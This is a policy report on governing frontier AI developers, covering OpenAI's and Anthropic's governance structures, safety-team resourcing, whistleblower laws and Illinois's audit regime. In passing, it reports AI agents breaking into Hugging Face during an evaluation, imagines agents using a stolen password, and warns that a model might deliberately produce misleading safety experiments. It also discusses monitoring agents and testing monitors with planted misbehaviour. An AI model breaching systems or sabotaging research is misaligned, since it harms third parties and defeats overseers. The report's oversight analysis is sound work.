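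The scope of the duty depends on what counts as a safety issue. The memorandum includes everything safety committee members do in that role, but other cases are unclear. A very large contract for computing power looks like a financial decision, even though it may force the company to release models quickly to pay for it. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, nevertheless welcomed the duty as a critical foundation for the other terms.

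The Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's non-profit rather than the company. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the non-profit and the company must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. This right is broader than a veto over launches and, because the committee's remit includes development, could arguably cover a model that only OpenAI's own staff use.

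The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but may not be a director of the company. The first chair under the terms was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives whatever its directors receive.

Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' written notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker appointment rights or a headquarters outside the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and charge the non-profit for them. OpenAI must also notify him before any material change to the safety committee's authority. Senior managers must be available to his office every quarter, and members of a non-profit board committee twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards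 the mission and give the non-profit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Critics doubted that the agreements achieved much. One, Weissman, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* But since October 2025 OpenAI has had to tell two attorneys general before weakening the committee, which it could previously have done without telling anybody.

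### Why the same terms cannot simply be imposed on Google

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it was a charity. A charity has no owners to sue its directors if they misuse its assets, so American states give that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In California, a statute on charitable trusts makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of non-profits from other states that do business there. OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, and a lawsuit from either office could have delayed the restructuring for years.

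Google, Meta and Anthropic have stockholders and no charitable parent. An attorney general can still sue them for fraud or for breaking consumer law but, with no charitable assets to protect, has no basis for asking who appoints their directors. Being a public benefit corporation does not change this. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A worried investor could afford that, but an investor who sues is more likely to object to too much caution than to too little.

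A state would need a new statute to put similar conditions on an ordinary developer. It would also be limited by the rule that courts normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it is incorporated. Delaware could change its corporate law, though companies can reincorporate elsewhere. Congress could avoid the problem by legislating for the whole country, as it has done for banks.

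### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up a similar structure voluntarily. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is intended to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic says they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only practical use is to elect and remove certain directors.

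The founders of Anthropic limited the power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. A large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees, and the required majority would rise as the company's technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, described the trust as a "modest experiment".

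Anthropic changed its governance structure as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September 2026 that the seven co-founders would jointly hold a single new share, Class F, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The founders decide by majority how to vote the share. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The Class F share gives the founders the decisive vote on the other three, so outside investors cannot elect a director whom both the trust and the founders oppose.

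NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot fire the chief executive directly but could appoint four directors who would. It is less clear whether the trust would win a serious fight with the founders. On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while employees are divided or on its side. thezvi also sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has also appointed former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

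Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, and exempts such companies from some governance rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee for board nominations and governance. The trust is meant to keep the company's leaders in check, but its power over the board allowed one of them onto a committee that would otherwise have had only independent members. When Anthropic filed, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, is chaired by a machine-learning researcher.

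The biggest legal difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is in their directors' duties. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, even on safety questions. OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on those questions. OpenAI must also notify a public official before weakening its arrangement. Anthropic must tell its investors when it amends its charter, but no official has a comparable right to review the change in advance.

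### What happened in 2026

The trust was in place in February but did not stop Anthropic from dropping its general promise to pause. The November pause on new releases came less than two weeks after the listing. An ordinary listed company might have faced a shareholder revolt, and Anthropic's founders had made sure that they could survive one. But Dario Amodei announced the pause in his own essay, so it is better evidence of the founders' willingness to pause than of the trust's power over them.

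Protection from shareholders also doesn't reduce what a company has to pay its suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months is about twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but a pause lasting years would be very hard to pay for, regardless of who elects the board.

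OpenAI's terms should survive a stock market listing, since the non-profit would keep its appointment rights for as long as it held the Class N shares, whoever bought the rest. It is less clear how the safety committee has used its powers. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The committee may have insisted on the delay, approved it or merely heard about it. Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The secrecy is understandable for security reasons, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the committee uses its powers.

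The committee's best-known power is to halt releases. That would not have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, because no release was involved. To prevent the break-in, the committee would have had to learn about the evaluation beforehand and see why it was dangerous.

The committee depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it what they know. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies, that OpenAI had fired them from its safety and alignment staff and that its handling of the matter had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal. But if they are right about the effect on their colleagues, Kolter could attend every board meeting and still not learn what the engineers know.

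## Safety teams and internal channels for raising concerns

OpenAI's engineers can warn Kolter only about dangers they have had the time and computing power to look for. At a frontier developer, this work is usually done by a safety team, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own AI systems. California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to have one. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to have an internal checking team, but the Accord does not set its size or budget.

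A legislature that wanted to go further could require safety teams to have a minimum number of staff, a minimum amount of money or computing power, independence from the managers who want to launch, or authority over decisions. A company can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it could employ five hundred safety researchers who have no say in a launch, or give a veto to a head of safety who has no staff to run the tests.

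### Four possible rules

| What the law demands | A rule a legislature could write | How an inspector would check it | How a company could meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | At least 10 percent of technical staff work mainly on safety | Compare the payroll with what people actually did in recent months | Rename existing jobs |
| Money or computing power | At least 10 percent of the computing used for research goes to safety research each quarter | Read the logs that record which team ran each job on the company's chips | Count work that mostly makes the product sell better, or offer the team chips only when nobody else wants them |
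| Independence | The head of safety reports to a board committee, and nobody in charge of research or products sets the team's pay or budget | Examine pay decisions, budget requests and the reasons people left | Change the organisation chart but let the head of research decide who gets promoted |
| Authority | No release or large internal run starts without written approval from the head of safety, unless the chief executive overrules it and tells the board why | Pick past launches and compare the date of approval with the date the work began | Appoint somebody who approves everything, or split a large run into several small ones |

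Headcount is the easiest of these to write into a statute and probably the easiest to fake. Suppose the invented incumbent has 3,000 technical staff, of whom 150 work on safety. A 10 percent rule requires 300. The company moves 150 product-security engineers, who protect customers' accounts and fix security flaws in its apps, into a new "AI safety and security" division, where they keep the same managers and tasks. The company now reports 300 safety staff and complies with the law, but still only 5 percent of its technical staff do safety work.

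An inspector could catch this by asking each engineer what they did last month. Some answers would be hard to classify, though, because the same engineer may spend part of a week stopping thieves from copying a frontier model, which reduces a catastrophic risk, and part of it protecting customers' passwords, which mostly does not. The company could instead reduce its total number of engineers. If it moved 1,500 other engineers to an outside contractor, its original 150 safety staff would make up 10 percent of the 1,500 who remained.

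The incumbent could easily afford to comply honestly. Hiring 150 new researchers at $500,000 each would cost $75 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of its $80 billion in revenue. Finding them would be harder, because every large developer would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists, including those who now work for universities and government testing bodies.

Aviation shows why a rule on independence has to cover pay and dismissal as well as reporting lines. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of this unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order of furloughs.

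By 2025, most developers had put little in writing about who held authority. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto under most companies' safety frameworks, and many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for a decision to pause development.

A legislature that could pass only one of these rules should probably choose the one that gives the head of safety authority to stop a launch. Launch approvals leave dated records, which an inspector can check without deciding what counts as safety research. A head of safety with this authority can also use it to bargain for staff and chips, whereas a large team without it depends on managers choosing to listen. The head of safety would still need protection against dismissal, similar to what EU law gives banks' heads of risk.

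### A third of the budget, a fifth of the compute

The best-known proposal for a minimum share of AI spending on safety came from 25 researchers, several of them among the most prominent in AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The researchers wanted safety funding comparable to the funding for making AI more capable, and they cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

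The proposal to devote a third of spending to safety research was an appeal to companies and funders, and it would need much tighter wording as a statute. Its list of safety research includes making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, reducing bias, understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A company would pay for some of this anyway, since customers dislike unreliable products. An established company that counted generously might find it was already close to a third.

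OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged to give the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received the promised 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge had no schedule and no public accounting, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

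The phrase "to date" also made the pledge smaller than it sounded, because it fixed the amount at 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the company kept acquiring more. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months, 20 percent of its starting stock would be 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. If a rule required a share of current computing power instead, the amount set aside would grow with the developer's total.

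That doubling rate comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a developer divides its chips. The model starts with 50 percent for research that makes models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. If a law simply raised the safety share to 15 percent, the developer could choose whether to take the extra 10 points from serving customers or from capability research. Taking them from serving customers would leave new capabilities on schedule. Taking them from capability research would slow development and give safety researchers more time before each advance, but it would also keep the world longer at each dangerous stage.

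Gan also asks whether a regulator should commit to fixed shares before anybody knows how well safety research works. In the cases he tested, committing early did little harm unless the safety work also made models more capable. This gives some support to legislators who have to set a number now, but the result depends on assumed risks and growth rates. Safety research also often does make models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

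Current figures on safety spending are much harder to find than proposals. The 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption. He also cites the 2026 accounts of a leading developer that spent at most 27 percent of its computing expenditure on serving paying customers, but the accounts do not separate safety research from capability research. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, with no separate item for safety. Public headcounts are also scarce and quickly go out of date. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left, an estimate that depended on whom he counted.

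A legislature that set a quota today would therefore not know whether it was asking companies to double their efforts or to do less than they already do. It would do better to first require large developers to report each year, under a common definition, how many staff and how much computing power they devote to safety. A couple of years of reports would show how high a minimum might have to be to change what companies do, and would give employees published figures to dispute.

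### Adequate resources in Europe

The measure on resources in the EU's Code of Practice requires a signatory's board, or whichever body manages the company, to oversee the resources given to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources must be appropriate to the risks of the company's models. They include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, but the Code sets no quota for any of them.

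This avoids setting a fixed percentage, which would be too high for some companies and too low for others. A developer with one model might need 40 safety researchers, while one that lets thousands of agents work on its internal network might need several hundred. The list is also sensible, because a team with plenty of staff may lack chips or may not hear about a launch until the week before.

A requirement for "appropriate" resources gives an inspector little to measure. A company's board could review a two-page budget once a year and declare it adequate. The EU's AI Office could ask more specific questions, such as how many tests the company's framework promised, how many the safety team finished before release, and how often the team was refused computing power it had asked for. If the team had to drop a third of its planned tests because it lacked chips, its resources were not adequate,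 even if the board had declared that they were.

### What a nuclear control room can teach

American nuclear regulation sets minimum staffing levels, which make sense because the duties of those staff are well understood. When a power station with a single reactor is running, each shift must include at least two senior operators and two operators. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines and licenses each operator.

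A company would struggle to meet this rule by giving other staff new job titles, because operators need a licence and an inspector can count them in the control room. The regulator can also study how many people are needed to run the reactor and deal with an emergency, then change the required number when the work changes. In 2021 the commission's staff accepted a proposal by the reactor designer NuScale to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators, after NuScale had analysed the operators' tasks and tried the arrangement in a simulator.

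Nobody can say how many safety researchers it takes to discover how to control a future model. But some of a developer's safety work resembles running a control room, and the staff needed for that can be calculated. Suppose the incumbent's monitoring software raises 200 alerts a day about its 5,000 agents, and a person needs 15 minutes to examine each one. Those alerts take 50 hours to examine, so the company needs at least eight reviewers a day if each can do seven hours. It also needs somebody awake at night who can switch the agents off.

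Minimum staffing rules suit monitoring much better than they suit research. A state could require that a trained person examine every serious alert within an hour, and that someone with authority to stop the agents always be on duty. An inspector could check the rota and the response times. The company might cheat by making its monitor less sensitive, since fewer alerts would require fewer people. The inspector would therefore also need to plant some bad behaviour and check that the monitor detects it.

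### When AI systems do the safety research

A headcount rule is also a good measure of safety effort only if people do most of the work. If the incumbent gave its 300 safety researchers 500 agents, and gave its other 2,700 technical staff 50,000 agents to build stronger models, it would still satisfy a 10 percent rule, even though the safety researchers would have only about 1 percent of the agents. The rule might discourage useful automation, because a company that could do more safety research with 200 people and better tools would still have to employ 300.

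A rule on computing power works better, since the chips count toward it whether a person or an agent is using them. Computing power is also easier to observe from outside. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. They have far more trouble telling whether the customer's agents are doing safety research or capability research. An agent could use the same software and chips to look for deception in a model and then to make that model better at programming.

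Even if a developer does devote 10 percent of its computing to safety research, this may improve safety less than the figure suggests. AI agents could produce hundreds of experiments a day, some of them wrong, and a badly behaved model might deliberately produce misleading ones. Researchers who understand the experiments well enough to find mistakes would have to check the results that the company relied on, and their time would be the scarce resource.

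A better rule for such a company would require a named person to check each important safety result before a launch depended on it, and to record how they checked it. The amount of checking would then determine how many people the company needed, much as it does in the control room. The rule would make it harder to replace the safety team with software that nobody reviewed, though it would not guarantee that the company did enough research.

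### How a required reporting channel works

Even a well-staffed safety team is of little use if its members are afraid to report what they find. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. A month earlier, Vox had reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

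The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to provide a reasonable internal process through which certain employees can report concerns anonymously. An employee can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must then send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken in response.

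At the incumbent, a member of the risk staff might discover that the 5,000 agents had started before anyone on her team saw the hacking tests. She files a report through an outside web portal, which gives her a case number and lets the company reply without learning her name. A month later she reads in an update that the company has interviewed the head of research. If nothing has happened after three updates, she has a dated record to take to the attorney general.

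The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This duty does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The board committee might therefore learn about the missing tests from an employee's report even if the chief executive had kept them off its agenda. But the agents' three-month run could be over by then, so an urgent report needs a faster route than the law requires.

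The act gives the company a good deal of discretion. It does not define a reasonable process or specify who must investigate, so the head of research's deputy might end up investigating the head of research. Repeating "still under review" in every monthly update would arguably comply. Complainants may also not stay anonymous for long, because if only six people knew about the missing tests, the company could probably guess who had complained.

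### California, Illinois and New York compared

California's law requires an anonymous process for raising concerns, monthly updates, and quarterly disclosure to officers and directors, and the Illinois General Assembly copied the wording almost exactly. Law firms' summaries disagree about California's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* treats all three as ways in which Illinois goes beyond California. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Mondaq reposted, mentions California's anonymous process but neither of the other duties. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports the monthly update.

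The New York State Senate bill that produced the final text of New York's act contains no section on whistleblowers and no duty to set up an internal channel for raising concerns. Employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which covers every industry and is set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*.

| | California | Illinois | New York |
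|---|---|---|---|
| When the protection applies | Since 1 January 2026 | AI-specific rules from 1 January 2027 | Already, under general law |
| Anonymous channel | Required of large frontier developers | Required of large frontier developers | Not required |
| Monthly update to the person who reported | Required | Required | Not required |
| Reports shared with officers and directors | At least quarterly | At least quarterly | Not required |
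| Whom the main protection covers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The same group, with wider protection under general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| Whether staff must usually tell a supervisor before going to the state | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |

The AI-specific rules in California and Illinois protect fewer people than their titles suggest, because a "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The risk officer who missed the hacking tests plainly qualifies, but a network engineer who notices the agents using a stolen password may not, even though she could easily be the first to see the danger.

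The network engineer's legal protection depends on where she works. In California, the general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law, such as the company ignoring its own published framework. It would not clearly protect her if the agents were dangerous but the company had broken no rule. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and legislators amended it to mention violations of the AI act as well. New York has no whistleblower rules specific to AI, but its general law also covers such dangers, so on this point it protects her better than California does.

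New York also protects former employees and independent contractors, such as an outside specialist paid to attack a developer's models. California's and Illinois's AI rules refer only to employees. A separate Illinois bill would have included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks.

The main weakness of New York's law is that an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to the state, and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Many AI cases might fit one of these exceptions, but an employee who depends on her salary may be reluctant to report without knowing whether a judge would agree.

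### Protection from retaliation

California and Illinois forbid all frontier developers from punishing covered employees for protected reports, even developers too small to be required to have an anonymous channel. Developers also may not use a policy or contract to stop these employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to that list. A confidentiality agreement could still protect trade secrets in general, but it could not lawfully stop a covered employee from telling the state about a catastrophic danger.

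California makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. Suppose the incumbent fires its risk officer two months after her report and blames poor performance. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the firing would discourage her colleagues from raising concerns. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

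The Illinois AI act has none of these provisions about proof, temporary orders or legal fees, and it gives employees no right to sue under it, so she would have to rely on the general Whistleblower Act. In New York she could seek her job back, lost wages and, if the company acted wilfully, punitive damages. But the company has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and she may have to pay its legal costs if the court finds her case had no basis.

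The civil penalties in California and Illinois do not apply to a missing channel. They cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's framework and, in Illinois, missing audits. They reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. An employee in California could arguably sue to make the company set up a channel, since the act allows lawsuits over violations of any part of the section that requires one. Illinois's outside auditors need not test whether the channel works, because they must check compliance only with the framework and transparency rules, which are in a different section.

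Illinois's act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but refers to reports made under Section 30, which concerns how the act fits with other laws, instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court might read the exemption as legislators presumably intended, and other exemptions may apply, but a worried employee should not have to depend on that. California's exemption refers to the correct chapter.

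### Do people use these channels?

Employees in other industries do use internal reporting channels. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to offer a confidential, anonymous channel for accounting complaints. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examined more than a million internal reports from companies that used the same hotline provider. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The study doesn't prove that the hotlines prevented lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, but it does suggest that a channel with no reports is a bad sign.

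Employees also find problems that auditors and regulators miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in 82 percent of the cases where the employee was publicly named, the employee said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. An anonymous channel addresses this risk as long as nobody works out who made the report.

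Boeing already had a channel for raising concerns, called Speak Up, when an expert panel examined its safety culture. The panel found that employees were confused about which reporting system to use and doubted that reports would stay confidential. Many preferred to tell their manager. Requiring a channel therefore does not ensure that the employees who most need it will use it.

There is little evidence on how internal channels work at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only developer it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of covered employees' reports, limited to those the attorney general has reviewed. The summary need not show how many employees used their company's internal channel, how long investigations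 took, or whether anything changed. Legislators could fill this gap at little expense by requiring each large developer to publish those figures, though a company with few employees might have to combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone.

The EU's Code of Practice lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, which include staff using internal channels, the company acting on their reports, and anonymous surveys finding that people are comfortable raising concerns. These are better tests than whether a channel exists. An inspector could also send a test report through the company's portal and check who answers it and how soon.

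## Outside audits, penalties and the reach of state law

A state that requires a committee, an officer or a reporting channel needs a way to check whether it works. The state can read what the company publishes, wait for an employee to complain, send its own inspectors, or make the company hire an outside auditor. Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

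### An Illinois audit from start to finish

From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires the hypothetical incumbent, with $80 billion in revenue, to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Neither duty applies to the hypothetical laboratory with $40 million in revenue.

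The incumbent chooses and pays its own auditor. The Illinois act does not include a list of approved firms, but neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". If one of the auditor's engineers owned shares in the incumbent, the report would have to disclose the conflict, but no rule expressly bars her from working on the audit. The act also doesn't mention other business between the two companies, so a judge would have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. By contrast, since 2002 federal law has barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

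The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have detailed standards of this kind, but frontier AI safety has no settled equivalent. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued at a Washington panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

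The incumbent must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes or copies away. They could easily disagree about what is necessary. If the auditor asks for the messages between the head of research and the risk staff in the week before the 5,000 agents started, the incumbent might offer meeting minutes instead. The act has no procedure for settling such disputes, but the auditor must describe the information it reviewed, so it could record the refusal.

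Suppose the incumbent's framework promised that the risk staff would see all hacking tests before any large internal run. The auditor compares the date the staff received the tests with the date the agents started, and finds that the tests arrived a week late. The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the power given to the senior staff who carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and their methods.

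Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself.

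DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators exempted unredacted copies held by officials from the freedom of information law, which suggests they expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could presumably demand a copy during a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should at least survive.

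The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If the agents ran for three months in the spring of 2028, the public might first read about the late tests in 2029, after several newer models had come out.

### Compliance with a framework the company wrote

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and need not judge whether the framework was good enough. Suppose the framework had required only that the chief executive "consider the views" of the risk staff. If he considered them, disagreed, and started 5,000 agents based on a test with 50, the auditor would have to report that the company had complied.

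The act also limits the audit to its section on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor need not check whether the company reported an incident to the state within 72 hours. Skadden describes a broader audit of compliance with the whole act, as does Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

One clause in that section does give the auditor a reason to examine the safeguards themselves. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If the incumbent had publicly claimed that it could stop its agents at any moment, a thorough auditor would test whether it could.

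Having auditors check compliance before they judge adequacy has advantages. Experts disagree about what adequate safeguards look like, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether a test result arrived before a certain date. California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026, but it has nobody whose regular job is to check that they do. Checking compliance would also teach auditors how developers work, which they would need to know before anyone could trust them to judge adequacy.

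However, an audit gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company could even weaken its framework before the auditor arrives, as long as it published the change and a justification. Customers who read that a developer "substantially complied" may also assume that its models are safe.

Illinois made a defensible choice for the first few years, because a company that ignores its own safety rules is unlikely to be safe, whatever those rules contain. But a clean audit report is little evidence of safety if the developer's framework is weak, and legislators should not treat it as a substitute for judging the safeguards.

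Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess whether the frameworks of "very large frontier developers" adequately mitigate catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50. Illinois leaves out this question of adequacy. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, likes that the bill sets a public standard but leaves the testing methods to competing verifiers. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. But if the methods differ, developers will be tempted to hire the most lenient verifier, so the system would work only if officials noticed lenient assessments and were willing to revoke licences.

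### Who could do the audits

Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first. Traditional auditors and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may be too close to the developers. Firms that audit cybersecurity could probably adapt, and have until 2028 to hire people who understand frontier models. The White House Accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, which should give the profession a head start of about a year.

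Illinois will not need many auditors, since there are so few companies at the frontier, but having so few potential clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditing firm with three such clients might lose a third of its income if it upset one of them. A shortage of auditors could help if other developers were waiting to hire the same firm, but a young firm that had built its business around a single client would find it hard to write a damning report.

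Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who spoke on the same panel as Schruers, said Utah legislators are considering how to prevent this conflict when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A state could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a charge on developers. Illinois would already have a way to raise the money, because from January 2027 it will charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act.

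Two California measures of 2026 concern those who check AI systems: SB 813 covers independent verification, and AB 1405 covers a register of AI auditors. As Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification without requiring it, but an overly lenient certifier could have shielded a careless developer from lawsuits by people it had harmed. A register of auditors is a simpler measure that can help clients find an auditor and let others look up who offers audits, but registration does not show that a firm can judge the quality of a hacking test.

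California's SB 53 still doesn't require outside audits, so demand for audits there depends on other laws and on companies' own choices. Virginia has told state officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would be feasible.

New York is trying an outside reviewer that developers do not hire. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Its staff could comment on the quality of a framework, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. But the centre can examine only what developers or the law let it see, and an Illinois auditor has a much clearer right to internal documents.

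### Fines and the people who impose them

All three states cap the main civil penalty for a first violation at $1 million. New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for later violations. Illinois also copied New York's register and small daily fine for failing to file, but requires companies to renew their statements every year instead of every two years.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
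|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Highest fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | The same |
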